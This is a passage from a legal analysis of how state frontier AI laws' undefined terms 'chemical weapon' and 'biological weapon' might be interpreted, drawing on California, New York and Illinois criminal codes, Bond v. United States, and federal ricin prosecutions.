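For industrial chemicals, the definition treats the release itself as the weapon. A release counts when a person knowingly uses a dangerous industrial chemical with intent to cause harm, and the use puts people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death, or endangers the environment. Opening the valve on a chlorine tank to hurt the neighbors is therefore the use of a weapon of mass destruction, although the stored chlorine isn't one. This definition fits "release" in the weapons clause better than "creation", since there is no object to create. It would also exclude an accidental leak from a pesticide plant.

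California exempts some conduct from its weapons crimes without changing the definition of a weapon of mass destruction. The article doesn't prohibit lawful industrial, agricultural or commercial use of chemicals. It also doesn't apply to universities, companies, hospitals or individuals doing scientific or public health research, if they have registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention where the rules require it. A registered laboratory's plague culture is still a weapon of mass destruction, but the laboratory commits no crime under the article by keeping it.

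### New York Penal Law 490.05

New York's code defines both "biological weapon" and "chemical weapon". Section 490.05 of the Penal Law defines a biological weapon as "any biological agent, toxin, vector, or delivery system or combination thereof". A biological agent is, roughly, any microorganism, virus or infectious substance that can cause disease in any living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage the environment.

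This definition covers organisms that nobody intends to use as weapons. For example, mold that a student grows on a plate for a school project is a biological weapon because it can spoil food. The section excludes agents in their natural environment that nobody has cultivated, collected or extracted, so mold on a forgotten loaf is exempt. That exclusion doesn't mention vectors, so a wild mosquito arguably counts as a biological weapon.

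A chemical weapon includes "a toxic chemical or its precursors". It also includes munitions, related equipment and even any device designed to release dangerous radiation. Most of the wording comes from federal law and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with two changes. A toxic chemical must be able to cause death, serious physical injury or permanent harm, so temporary incapacitation isn't enough. The definition also has no exception for peaceful purposes, so the chlorine at a water treatment plant is a chemical weapon.

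The purpose limits are in a separate provision, New York Penal Law's *Section 490.70*, which says when the article's six weapons offenses don't apply. They don't apply to a defendant who possessed or used:

- a household product in the quantity and concentration that shops sell;
- a lawful self-defense spray;
- "a chemical weapon solely for a purpose not prohibited", if the type and quantity fit that purpose;
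- a biological agent, toxin or delivery system solely for protective, research or other peaceful purposes.

Under the third item, a lawfully held chemical is still "a chemical weapon" in New York. The fourth item has no quantity condition, so an honest researcher who keeps far more plague bacteria than the research needs has a defense under state law but might still violate federal law.

New York's offenses narrow the law's reach further. Second-degree possession, under Section 490.40 of the New York Penal Law, requires intent to kill or seriously injure more than two people, or to kill or seriously injure one person in order to intimidate the public or influence a government. Third-degree possession, under Section 490.37, covers only "select" agents, which state health regulations identify, and only in circumstances that show intent to kill or seriously injure someone. Section 490.47 does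 not require that intent. It punishes a person who releases a select agent with depraved indifference to human life and creates a grave risk of death or serious injury.

### The Illinois offenses

Article 29D of the Illinois Criminal Code covers terrorism. *Sec. 29D-10* defines "animal feed", "crops" and "processed food", but not "chemical weapon", "biological weapon" or "weapon of mass destruction". Under *Sec. 29D-14.9*, terrorism depends on what a person did and whether they meant to intimidate a large part of the population, so the kind of weapon doesn't matter.

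Two other offenses come closer. One is possession of a deadly substance, under the Illinois Criminal Code's *§ 29D-15.2* (2026). It applies to a person who possesses, makes or transports "any poisonous gas, deadly biological or chemical contaminant or agent, or radioactive substance", intending to use it to commit a felony or knowing that somebody else intends to. The sentence is 4 to 30 years. Because the offense requires this intent or knowledge, it needs no exemption for hospitals or factories that use these substances in their ordinary work.

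The other offense is causing a catastrophe, under *Sec. 29D-15.1* of the Illinois Criminal Code. It covers anyone who knowingly causes a catastrophe by releasing "poison, radioactive material, bacteria, virus" or another dangerous substance that is hard to confine. Serious injury to five people is enough for a catastrophe, whereas the AI law requires more than fifty. "Catastrophe" and "catastrophic" evidently refer to quite different scales of harm in the two laws, which is a reason to be careful about using one law to interpret the other.

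The legislature did not call the substance a weapon in either offense. Until 2010, it kept both offenses outside the terrorism article, in the Illinois Criminal Code's *Article 20.5* (2005), titled "Causing a Catastrophe; Deadly Substances".

### An unmodified culture with no delivery device

Suppose a man grows several liters of *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, in his garage with expert-level help from an AI model. He hasn't altered the strain, and he has no device for spreading it because he plans to pour it over restaurant salad bars by hand.

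In New York, the *Salmonella* culture is a biological weapon, and would be even without his plan. In California, it probably isn't a weapon of mass destruction, because *Salmonella* isn't on the restricted list and pouring by hand is unlikely to count as a "mechanical means" of dissemination. A prosecutor could argue that the defendant prepared it for use as a weapon, and that the definition isn't exhaustive because it only says what the term "includes". The Illinois offense would apply if a jury found *Salmonella* "deadly", but the culture would be a deadly agent rather than a weapon.

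The answers change with the species and with who has the culture:

| Unmodified culture, no device | California: weapon of mass destruction? | New York: biological weapon? | Illinois: deadly-substance offense? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plague, attacker's garage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Salmonella*, attacker's garage | Probably not | Yes | Only if it is "deadly" |
| Plague, registered hospital laboratory | Yes, but the laboratory is exempt from the crimes | Yes, but the laboratory is exempt from the crimes | No |
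| *Salmonella*, hospital laboratory | No | Yes, but the laboratory is exempt from the crimes | No |

Suppose the hospital's plague culture escapes and makes sixty people seriously ill, and a model had given expert help to the laboratory that grew it. If the risk was foreseeable and the help contributed materially, a court using only New York's definition would find that the model helped create a biological weapon, and the developer would have 72 hours to report. A court using only California's definition would reach the same result for plague, but not for *Salmonella*. An Illinois court would have no definition to apply, and few people would call the hospital's culture a weapon in ordinary English.

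### The case for borrowing

The case for borrowing the criminal code's definitions is strongest in New York. The legislature that passed the RAISE Act also wrote section 490.05, both laws address mass-casualty attacks, and both use the words "chemical" and "biological" to describe a "weapon". Because the legislature had already defined "biological weapon" at length, it might reasonably expect a court to consider that definition when interpreting the RAISE Act.

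The case for applying the Penal Code definition to the AI law is weaker in California because the two laws use different terms. A court would have to treat "weapon of mass destruction" as another name for the weapons in the AI law, and the match is poor. The Penal Code term covers a truck used to cause a deadly explosion but excludes some biological agents until someone weaponizes them.

The argument is weak in Illinois. A court could try to read "deadly biological or chemical contaminant or agent" as the definition of a weapon, but the legislature never offered it as one. The findings at the start of the Illinois Criminal Code's *Article 29D* (2005) describe the article as a complement to federal law, which might lead a judge to use the federal definitions instead.

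### The case against borrowing

The definitions sections in all three codes apply only to their own article. New York's begins "As used in this article", and California's and Illinois's open similarly. This is a fair but not decisive objection to using the definitions to interpret the AI statutes. Drafters add such phrases out of habit, and the phrases limit where a definition is binding but don't stop a judge from using it as evidence elsewhere. The objection is stronger in Illinois, where the General Assembly expressly borrowed another act's definition of artificial intelligence but none for weapons.

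Right after the weapons clause, the AI laws name the crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft, but they name no weapons crime. This omission is weaker evidence than it may seem that the drafters meant to avoid the definitions in state weapons law. The named crimes describe what a model does on its own, so the drafters had to compare its conduct to a crime a human could commit. The weapons clause covers help that a model gives to somebody else. Murder and theft are also crimes in every state under much the same names, while a reference to California's section 11417 would have been useless to legislators in New York or Illinois who wanted to copy the text.

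The difference in purpose is more serious. A criminal code can define a weapon very broadly if each offense also requires a guilty state of mind, as New York's do. The AI laws have no such requirement for the people a model helps, so using New York's definition in them would cover ordinary microbiology. The drafting of the AI laws also suggests a different purpose from a criminal code's. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added its provisions to the Business and Professions, Government and Labor Codes, not the Penal Code, and the Illinois law is titled "An Act concerning business".

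Borrowing definitions from each state's criminal code would also undo the uniformity that the New York and Illinois legislatures seem to have wanted when they copied California's wording. Illinois lets developers comply by following a designated federal law with substantially equivalent requirements, which suggests that its legislature wanted a common system.

### How state courts treat related statutes

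California courts read two statutes together when they concern the same persons or things or have the same purpose, but they can apply this test strictly. In *Walker v. Superior Court* (1988), a mother had treated her daughter's meningitis with prayer, and the girl died. The mother relied on an exemption for spiritual treatment in a law that punished parents who failed to provide for their children. The California Supreme Court refused to extend the exemption to manslaughter and felony child endangerment because those laws had a different purpose. If two parts of the Penal Code about a parent's care of a child differ too much in purpose to be read together, a terrorism definition and a disclosure law for AI companies probably do too. Their wording also differs, so an attempt to borrow the definition in section 11417 seems unlikely to succeed.

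Illinois courts follow a similar rule, but no related statute contains a definition to apply, so an Illinois judge would almost certainly use the ordinary meaning.

New York is the hardest of the three states to predict. Its highest court, the Court of Appeals, readily harmonizes related provisions, as it did in *Matter of Albany Law School* (2012) with two sections of the Mental Hygiene Law on access to patients' records. But in *People v. Morales* (2012), it refused to read Article 490, the terrorism law, at its broadest. Prosecutors had used the law against a Bronx gang member, arguing that the gang meant to intimidate a civilian population. The court disagreed, partly because people don't normally think of gang violence as terrorism. Judges taking the same approach would probably not treat a hospital's cultures as biological weapons under a business law.

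New York's definition of "chemical weapon" already includes devices that release radiation. If a court used that definition to interpret the AI law, the word "radiological" in that law would be largely redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make words redundant.

A New York court could borrow section 490.05 together with the limits in section 490.70, which would produce a test close to the Chemical Weapons Convention's. This is the most sensible form of borrowing, but section 490.70 is written for defendants in six criminal offenses, so the court would have to adapt it to a developer assessing what its future users might do. The state office that administers the RAISE Act could make that change more easily by rule.

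## Bond v. United States and the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon"

*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the leading American case on the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". The Supreme Court decided that a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on a rival's front door had not used a chemical weapon, even though her conduct fitted the federal definition. A company that wants to read the weapons clause narrowly would probably cite the case. It helps less than it seems to, because the AI laws deal only with large-scale harm, and the Court accepted that fairly ordinary chemicals might be weapons if used against a whole city.

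### The crime and the charge

Chief Justice Roberts (2014) set out the facts of *Bond v. United States* for a majority of six. Carol Anne Bond was a microbiologist in Pennsylvania whose closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, became pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical manufacturer that employed her and used Amazon to buy a vial of potassium dichromate, a chemical used in printing photographs. Both chemicals can kill in high enough doses, but nobody disputed that Bond only wanted to give Haynes a rash. On at least 24 occasions between November 2006 and June 2007, she spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob. Haynes could see the chemicals and avoided them every time but one, when she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

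The local police took no action. Postal inspectors put cameras around the house and caught Bond stealing mail and stuffing potassium dichromate into the muffler of Haynes's car. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon under section 229. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the district court sentenced her to six years in prison.

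The prosecutors had an easy case on the wording of the statute, because the chemicals were toxic and hurting Haynes was not a peaceful purpose. Bond's lawyers replied that "peaceful" should mean "not warlike", which would have put a private grudge outside the statute. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania rejected that argument, although it admitted that the government's reading would turn every kitchen cupboard in America into a possible weapons cache. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) also found little doubt that a literal reading covered what Bond did.

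### How the majority avoided the literal definition

All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Bond had argued that the Constitution gave Congress no power to punish a local assault, even to carry out a treaty. Roberts did not rule on that argument, because the Court tries not to decide constitutional questions when it can resolve a case another way. He asked instead whether section 229 covered Bond's conduct.

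Roberts started from the principle that states have a general power to make criminal law and Congress does not. Courts therefore presume that a federal statute leaves local crimes to the states unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Jones v. United States* (2000), for example, the Court had refused to apply the federal arson law to an ordinary private home, because doing so would have brought almost every building in the country under the law. Roberts thought the government's reading of section 229 would likewise make almost every poisoning a federal crime.

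Courts normally use that presumption to resolve an ambiguity, but the definition of "chemical weapon" looked clear. Roberts found ambiguity in three circumstances taken together: the definition was improbably broad for that term, a literal reading would have serious consequences, and a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism didn't seem to require that reading. He concluded that in "this curious case" the Court could insist on a clear indication that Congress wanted to punish purely local crimes, and that a very broad definition was not enough.

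Roberts then turned to ordinary meaning, the part of the opinion that matters most for the AI laws. He wrote that an educated user of English would not describe Bond's crime as involving a chemical weapon. In his view, saying that someone used a chemical weapon is very different from saying that they used a chemical in a way that caused some harm, and the difference depends on both the chemical and the circumstances of its use.

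Bond's chemicals, as she used them, were not the sort that people associate with chemical warfare. Roberts also considered the circumstances. He cited dictionaries that define a weapon as an instrument of combat, and he thought nobody would call smearing a doorknob "combat". He also noted that Bond acted out of jealousy and meant to cause discomfort, and that the result was a burned thumb. But he added that the same two chemicals "might be chemical weapons if used, say, to poison a city's water supply".

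The majority also noted that most of the few earlier prosecutions under section 229 involved terrorist plots or substances that could seriously harm many people. One defendant had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people, and another had tried to get VX nerve agent and chlorine to attack a federal courthouse. Roberts wrote that nothing in the decision would stop such prosecutions.

Pennsylvania could have prosecuted Bond under its own laws on assault, reckless endangerment and harassment. It also had a law against weapons of mass destruction, including chemical agents, and Roberts inferred that state officials didn't think her crime fell under it. Their not charging her under that law is weak evidence of how they read it, since they had also declined to charge her with assault.

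### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had rewritten a clear statute, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito joined that part of his concurrence. The three voted to reverse only because they believed the Constitution did not allow Congress to rely on a treaty to punish Bond's conduct.

In his concurrence, which Counsel Stack prints after Roberts's opinion, Scalia accepted that a term's ordinary meaning can resolve an ambiguity in its definition. For example, if a definition of "breeze" contains the word "draft", readers know that "draft" doesn't mean military conscription or beer. But he argued that courts must follow a clear definition even when it departs from ordinary usage, because otherwise there would be little point in writing definitions. He accused the majority of declaring the text ambiguous because it disliked the consequences.

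He also objected that the new test was too vague for a criminal law. Detergent under the kitchen sink was apparently no longer a chemical weapon, but he asked what would happen if somebody used it to poison a neighborhood water fountain. People would have to weigh all the circumstances, he argued, to know whether they were committing a felony.

Scalia's reading of the text seems right. A post on the Marquette University Law School faculty blog agreed with him that Congress had supplied the clear statement the majority wanted by defining "chemical weapon" so broadly. The legal scholar Michael Dorf (2014), in *Why Can't Consequences Create Ambiguity?*, also had reservations about the majority opinion, but he disliked the separate opinions by Scalia and Thomas too.

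### Chlorine in a driveway, mercury in a hospital

Two federal appeals courts had to apply *Bond* within a year, and both treated it as an exception for small private attacks.

*United States v. Fries*, a Ninth Circuit opinion reprinted by FindLaw, concerns Todd Fries, whose company had resurfaced a couple's driveway in Arizona. The couple, unhappy with the work, stopped payment on a $200 check. In August 2009 they woke to find buckets of chlorine chemicals burning outside and their front door, windows and garage sealed with expanding foam. The chemicals produced a cloud about 1,000 feet long and 100 feet high, which a fire chief followed for roughly three and a half miles. Deputies evacuated the neighborhood, and several people, including some deputies, had burning eyes and throats.

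Fries was sentenced to about twelve and a half years in prison. He argued that section 229 did not apply to a crime against private property, but the court upheld his conviction because the gas could have severely harmed many people. The decision was easy because Roberts had named this prosecution as one that *Bond* would not disturb.

The Second Circuit had a harder case in *United States v. Kimber*, with an opinion by Judge Gerard Lynch (2015). Martin Kimber, a pharmacist, was angry about his care and his bills at Albany Medical Center in New York. On four days between March 2011 and March 2012, he left liquid mercury around the hospital. He put several pounds in places that included the area near the emergency room's triage window, and later put some in the cafeteria's salad bar, toaster and chicken tenders. Nobody suffered mercury poisoning.

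Kimber argued that his crime was local, that it caused no significant injury and that anyone can buy mercury. Lynch rejected all three points. The hospital was the only trauma center within 150 miles, so closing part of it could affect a whole region. Kimber had put many people at risk of serious harm, and that was enough. Chlorine is commercially available too, yet the Supreme Court plainly thought a chlorine bomb could be a chemical weapon. Lynch added that Kimber wanted to frighten the public away from the hospital, which made the attacks "quintessential terrorism".

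The same court later upheld a conviction for trying to acquire ricin, even though the defendant relied on *Bond* (Patterson Belknap, *Circuit Affirms Conviction Under Biological Weapons Act*).

Fries and Kimber both acted on private grudges, as Bond did, and used chemicals sold to the public. They differ from her mainly in how many people they endangered. Kimber's wish to cause panic may also have mattered, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Fries's conviction without finding anything similar.

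These two decisions are limited evidence of what "chemical weapon" means in ordinary English, because both courts started from the broad federal definition and asked whether *Bond* took the defendant's conduct out of it. A court interpreting SB 53 would instead have to ask whether people would call the thing a chemical weapon, and many people would hesitate to say that about mercury in a salad bar. Roberts's remark about a city's water supply is better evidence because he made it while explaining the ordinary meaning, although he said only "might".

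### Which parts of the reasoning apply to the AI laws

In *Bond*, a federal court interpreted a federal statute, so judges in California, New York or Illinois don't have to follow it when interpreting state law. They could still find parts of its reasoning persuasive.

The concern about state authority in Bond does not apply when a state court interprets its own state's AI law. A state legislature has the general power to legislate that Congress lacks, and California does not reduce another government's control over local crime when it regulates AI developers. The court therefore has no reason to presume that the legislature meant something narrower than it wrote.

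Two of the circumstances that Roberts relied on to find ambiguity are also missing or much weaker in the AI laws. These laws have no definition of "chemical weapon" that could reach improbably far, and a broad reading would expose companies to civil penalties rather than the prison terms in section 229. His point about context still applies, but section 229 came from a treaty about warfare and terrorism, while the AI laws are about catastrophic risk, so their context suggests harm to many people more than military use.

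The argument from ordinary meaning is stronger for the AI laws than it was in *Bond*. Scalia agreed that nobody would naturally describe Bond's conduct as combat, but he thought this was irrelevant because Congress had defined "chemical weapon" itself. The three state legislatures have not defined the term, so his objection doesn't arise for the AI laws unless a court first borrows a definition.

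If a state court borrowed the definition of "chemical weapon" in section 229F, it would also have to decide whether to adopt the Supreme Court's limit on that definition in Bond. The limit rests partly on a concern about federal power that a state court has no reason to share. But the choice would rarely matter, because the casualty threshold in the frontier AI statute already excludes the small private attacks that the limit covers.

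### An event that injures more than 50 people

Some language in *Bond* supports a narrow reading. A developer could point to the phrase "instruments of chemical warfare", the word "combat" in the dictionary definitions, and Roberts's statement that the core concerns of section 229 are war, assassination and terrorism. It might then test its models only on nerve agents, mustard gas and similar substances, and leave out industrial and laboratory chemicals.

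Roberts can't have meant "combat" in the strict dictionary sense. He thought potassium dichromate, a laboratory chemical, might be a chemical weapon if put in a city's water supply, and poisoning a reservoir is no more combat in that sense than smearing a doorknob is. He seems to require less extreme circumstances for a notorious chemical than for an ordinary one. A nerve agent could be a chemical weapon when used to assassinate one person, while a cleaning product would have to endanger a crowd.

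The AI laws already require the circumstances in which an ordinary chemical counts as a chemical weapon. Bond's crime seemed too small for the term mostly because it had one victim, caused a mild injury and was meant to cause discomfort. Those features are impossible or very unlikely in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Such an attack would also do far more harm than Fries or Kimber did, so if their attacks involved chemical weapons, a deliberate mass poisoning very likely would too.

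The word "weapon" still excludes some events on this reading, though a developer might object that it becomes redundant because any chemical that hurts enough people would qualify. People don't call a truck bomb made from fertilizer a chemical weapon, and nobody is attacking anyone in an industrial accident. *Bond* did not involve an accident, but the dictionary definitions Roberts quoted are all about attack and defense, and all his examples of chemical weapons involved somebody who wanted to do harm or had a dangerous substance without an evident good reason. So *Bond* does support a narrow reading for accidents.

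The table applies the ordinary meaning, as Roberts described it, to events that would each seriously injure more than 50 people, and compares it with the definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Event | Chemical weapon in the ordinary meaning? | Chemical weapon under the treaty definition? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An attacker puts potassium dichromate in a city's water | Probably | Yes |
| An attacker releases chlorine in a crowded street | Yes | Yes |
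| A terrorist group's nerve agent leaks before the planned attack | Yes | Yes |
| Nerve agent leaks from a laboratory that tests antidotes | Unclear | No, if the amount fits the research |
| A pesticide plant leaks toxic gas | No | No, if the amount fits the plant's needs |
| An attacker explodes a truck full of fertilizer | No | No |

The laboratory leak is a hard case because the chemical suggests a weapon but the circumstances don't, and Roberts didn't explain how to decide such cases. Some speakers would call the leaked nerve agent a chemical weapon because they think of nerve agents as weapons wherever they are, while others would call it only a dangerous sample. The treaty gives a clearer answer to a company that works with such laboratories.

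*Bond* is also less useful for the property threshold. Suppose someone contaminates a food company's warehouses, and the company has to destroy over $1 billion of stock before anyone eats it. If the contaminant would have poisoned customers, the case resembles Kimber's, where the risk of serious harm was enough. If it only made the food taste foul, few people would call it a chemical weapon, despite the cost.

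### Using the test in advance

Scalia's complaint about vagueness applies to developers too, since they have to assess a model before anyone has used it. But the problem is smaller than it was for section 229, because the AI laws specify the scale of harm. A developer has to decide whether its model could help somebody poison more than 50 people in one incident, not whether a poisoned water fountain is serious enough to count. The potassium cyanide case that Roberts cited also suggests that possession can be enough when the amount could kill hundreds, so a developer can treat making such an amount for an attack as creating a chemical weapon.

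A company relying on *Bond* should consider how an attacker would expose people to a chemical as carefully as it considers the chemical itself. Tests based on a list of war gases would miss a model that gave expert help with getting a common industrial poison into a water system.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its July wording, federal judges would have to interpret the undefined term "chemical weapon." The presumption about state authority probably wouldn't narrow the clause much. That presumption protects the states' control over matters such as local crime, while the bill regulates companies that sell AI models across the country. The bill would also expressly displace some state laws, so a court would have little doubt that Congress had considered the effect on the states.

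## Ricin and other toxins

Many people would think of ricin, a poison in castor beans, as a weapon, though few would think of Carol Anne Bond's two chemicals that way. Ricin could seem like a biological weapon because a plant makes it, or a chemical one because it can't infect anyone or reproduce. Legally it can be both, and the weapons clause lists both kinds, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them. It is harder to say whether a jar of purified toxin is a weapon at all before somebody has a way to expose people to it.

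### Why both conventions cover toxins

OPCW (2023) describes biotoxins as toxic chemicals that usually come from biological sources and vary widely in structure, size and the way they poison. *Biotoxin bootcamp*, a presentation for diplomats by Clapham, Vignati and Romero Cantú, states that some biotoxins are at least as toxic as the traditional nerve agents.

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention lists toxins alongside biological agents. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them through its general definition, which includes any chemical, natural or synthetic, that harms people through its chemical action on life processes. A government that stockpiles ricin for an attack therefore breaches both treaties. Both also allow peaceful work with toxins under the general purpose criterion, so a particular stock is seldom lawful under one treaty and unlawful under the other.

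The choice matters more for inspections, which only the chemical treaty has. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* puts two toxins, saxitoxin and ricin, in Schedule 1, the list with the strictest controls, which also includes mustard gas, the lewisites and the nitrogen mustards. Saxitoxin is a small molecule that causes a form of shellfish poisoning, and ricin is a large protein. Botulinum toxin is among the most poisonous substances known. It is on none of the schedules, but it is still a toxic chemical under the treaty's general definition.

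American law has the same overlap. Ricin is a "toxin" under the federal biological weapons law and a "toxic chemical" under the chemical weapons law. Under New York's Penal Law, ricin itself is both a biological weapon and a chemical weapon.

If an AI company has separate teams for chemical and biological risks, the overlap could lead each team to assume that the other is testing for toxins.

### The definition of "toxin" in section 178

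Section 178 of the federal criminal code defines "toxin" for the biological weapons crimes. The original version, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 101-298* (1990), covered any poisonous substance that a living organism produces and any poisonous "isomer, homolog, or derivative" of such a substance, whatever its origin or method of production. An exact synthetic copy of a natural poison was therefore also a toxin.

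Congress added to the definition of "toxin" in 1996 and 2002, and the current text in the U.S. Code is hard to parse. A toxin is now "the toxic material or product" of an organism or infectious substance, "or a recombinant or synthesized molecule", still regardless of its origin or how it was made. Cells make a recombinant molecule from genetic material that scientists have spliced together. The older words about poisonous substances and their variants follow as examples of what the term "includes".

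The phrase about synthesized molecules makes more sense if it covers only synthetic versions of poisons that living things make. Read literally, it has no toxicity condition, so aspirin would be a toxin. Congress presumably meant "toxic" to apply to the whole list, but that would still make sarin a toxin, because it is a toxic molecule that chemists synthesize. The biological weapons law would then cover much of what Congress later put in a separate chemical weapons law. The courts in the main ricin cases didn't have to decide how to read the phrase, because ricin from castor beans is a toxin on any reading.

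The section doesn't define "isomer", "homolog" or "derivative". An isomer of a molecule has the same atoms in a different arrangement. A derivative is a substance made by altering another, and the section doesn't limit how large the alteration can be. Chemists use "homolog" for members of a series that differ by a repeating unit, such as one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms, while biologists use it for genes or proteins with a common ancestor. The chemists' meaning suits small molecules like saxitoxin, and the biologists' meaning suits proteins like ricin. A court could reasonably accept both, since the section covers both types of toxin.

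The word "poisonous" most naturally limits all three terms. Tetanus vaccine, for example, contains tetanus toxin that the manufacturer has chemically treated to make it harmless. The treated toxin is a derivative but isn't poisonous, so it falls outside the definition.

### Ricin as a "biological weapon" in ordinary English

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Levenderis* (2015) concerns Jeff Levenderis, who made ricin in his kitchen around 2000 and kept it in a coffee can in his freezer. It stayed there until January 2011, when he was in a nursing home and a friend looking after his house contacted the fire department. Levenderis told FBI agents the powder was ant poison, then admitted it was ricin. He had thought about setting fire to his house to kill himself and hanging bottles of ricin in the doorways to keep firefighters out. He had also planned to poison his stepfather's soup.

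Prosecutors charged him under section 175(a) with possessing a toxin for use as a weapon. He argued that his crime was purely local, relying on *Bond*, which the Supreme Court decided during his trial. He didn't dispute that his conduct fitted the statute's words.

The court upheld the conviction on November 12, 2015. It agreed that *Bond* affected how to read the biological weapons law, so it asked whether the type of toxin and its intended use brought the case within the ordinary meaning of "biological weapon". The court easily found that the type of toxin did, because ricin is deadly in very small amounts, has no known antidote, and is in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It thus used a list of chemicals to help show that a toxin was a biological weapon.

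The judges found the intended use a harder question. An expert had testified that Levenderis had enough ricin to kill at least 257 people if they inhaled it, though Levenderis argued that his product was too crude for that. The plan could also have exposed an unknown number of firefighters and neighbors. The court held that the danger of ricin and the "harmful, albeit bizarre" plan together made his ricin a biological weapon in the ordinary sense.

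Cheng Le tried to buy ricin on a hidden online market in December 2014. The seller was an FBI employee, who sent him a harmless substitute. Le had described a single intended victim but also said he had "buyers lining up". A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 16 years in prison. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction on August 27, 2018 (FindLaw, *US v. Le*, 2018).

Le argued that helping one client murder one person isn't combat, so the ricin wasn't a weapon. The Second Circuit replied that buying poison over the internet and having it mailed isn't a purely local crime, so *Bond* didn't require a narrow reading. The court also said that, in the ordinary meaning of the word, a weapon can be anything designed to injure or kill, such as a gun, whether or not it is used in combat. It added that when a toxin is especially deadly and "serves no other purpose than to kill", its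 type "may, by itself" be enough to make it a biological weapon.

That last remark gives less support than it seems to for treating the substance alone as a weapon. The court had several other reasons for its decision, and it was looking only for plain error because Le hadn't raised these arguments at trial. The claim that ricin has only one purpose is also wrong. Nobody designed ricin, and researchers have tested cancer drugs based on it. The court cited federal rules to show how dangerous ricin is, but those rules also let registered laboratories keep it.

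The two cases differ under the AI laws. According to the expert's evidence, Levenderis had enough ricin to pass the threshold of 50 deaths in one incident. A business like the one Le wanted to start could kill more people in total, but in separate murders, so help with it would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk even if each dose was a biological weapon.

### United States v. Gibbs and the missing list

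William Christopher Gibbs got ricin on himself in February 2017 and drove to a hospital in Fannin County, Georgia. Police found a bottle in his car whose contents tested positive for ricin. Prosecutors charged him under section 175b, which makes it a crime to possess a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on a federal list, without registering. They didn't try to prove that he planned to use the ricin as a weapon.

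Section 175b used to cite the wrong sections of the health department's regulations, missing the one that listed ricin. The House Judiciary Committee's *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019) traces the error to 2004, when Congress updated section 175b to refer to agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5. Three months later the department rearranged the regulations, putting its main list, including ricin, in section 73.3, a shorter list without ricin in section 73.4, and exemptions in section 73.5. Apparently nobody corrected the reference for more than a decade.

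Judge Richard Story dismissed the case on September 21, 2018, because the statute as written didn't cover ricin. According to WSOC-TV's *Ricin charges dropped against Georgia white supremacist*, he left open a charge under a different federal law.

The U.S. Congress closed the gap with an act that has the same name as the committee's report and became law on July 25, 2019. Section 175b now refers to the whole of part 73 of the regulations, so the department can move a list within that part without changing the crime. The registration offense has since worked as Congress intended in at least one ricin case. *Vienna man pleads guilty to illegally possessing ricin*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, reports that the defendant made the toxin at home in late 2022 or early 2023.

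The committee exaggerated when it claimed that the gap prevented the government from prosecuting people who possessed the missing agents. Levenderis's conviction under section 175(a) didn't depend on any list, and section 175(b) covers possession of a toxin without a reasonable peaceful justification.

*Gibbs* is therefore not evidence against treating ricin as a weapon, but it does show a risk of borrowing a list for the AI laws. If a state defined "biological weapon" by citing a section of federal regulations, a federal official could change what developers have to assess by renumbering that section. The undefined term in the AI laws is vague, but renumbering can't change its meaning.

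### Is the purified toxin a weapon?

On a narrow reading of the weapons clause, purified toxin is only an ingredient of a weapon, because ricin can't hurt a crowd until somebody finds a way to expose people to it. Some weapons law supports this reading. The Biological Weapons Convention uses the word "weapons" for delivery hardware and lists toxins separately. Section 175 makes it a crime to possess a toxin "for use as a weapon", which suggests that the toxin isn't already a weapon. California's penal code covers many agents only after somebody has weaponized them.

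On a broad reading, a toxin becomes a weapon when somebody makes or keeps it to attack people, with or without a device. *Levenderis* supports this reading. The ricin was powder in pill bottles, and the court called it a biological weapon because of its deadliness and the defendant's plan for it. The indictment described the ricin as both a toxin and a "delivery system". The word "release" in the clause also fits a substance better than a sprayer. An attacker who poisons food by hand needs no equipment that anyone would call a weapon, so the narrow reading would leave out some mass poisonings.

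The broad reading seems better for deliberate attacks. The choice of reading also matters less than it might seem. Even under the narrow reading, a model that gives expert help with purifying a toxin has helped to create whatever weapon the attacker puts it in, just as someone who makes the explosive for a bomb has helped to create the bomb. A developer that tested only for help with spreading toxins would be relying on a doubtful interpretation.

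The broad reading still depends on purpose. Food safety laboratories keep purified saxitoxin as a reference sample for testing shellfish. If deadliness alone were enough, as the Second Circuit suggested it might be, that sample could be a chemical or biological weapon, though few people would call it one. An accident with it would also be unlikely to reach the statutory threshold, because toxins don't spread from person to person.

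### Toxin variants designed with AI

AI design tools can produce new variants of known toxins. If a designer started from ricin, "derivative" in section 178 seems to cover the result, although a defendant could argue that a derivative must be made from the original substance, not from a computer model of it. It is less certain that "homolog" applies. Biologists use the word for proteins that share an evolutionary ancestor, which a protein designed on a computer doesn't have, though a court might accept a close resemblance. The words "synthesized molecule, whatever their origin" would probably cover most of these variants.

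A poisonous protein that resembles no natural toxin is the hardest case to classify, because it is not a homolog or derivative of one. It would be a toxin only if the definition's reference to synthesized molecules covers more than versions of natural poisons. Either way, it would be a toxic chemical under the Chemical Weapons Convention and section 229F, since those definitions depend on what a substance does to the body.

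A list of named toxins is less adaptable. Schedule 1 lists only "Ricin" and a registry number, but ricin varies even in nature. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has proposed a definition for inspectors that includes natural variations and human modifications "designed to maintain or enhance toxicity". The molecule has to keep ricin's basic two-part structure, and the definition covers only forms "originating from" the castor plant. A variant made without the plant might not qualify, however closely it resembled ricin.

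| Substance | "Toxin" under section 178? | "Toxic chemical" under the CWC? | Named in Schedule 1? |
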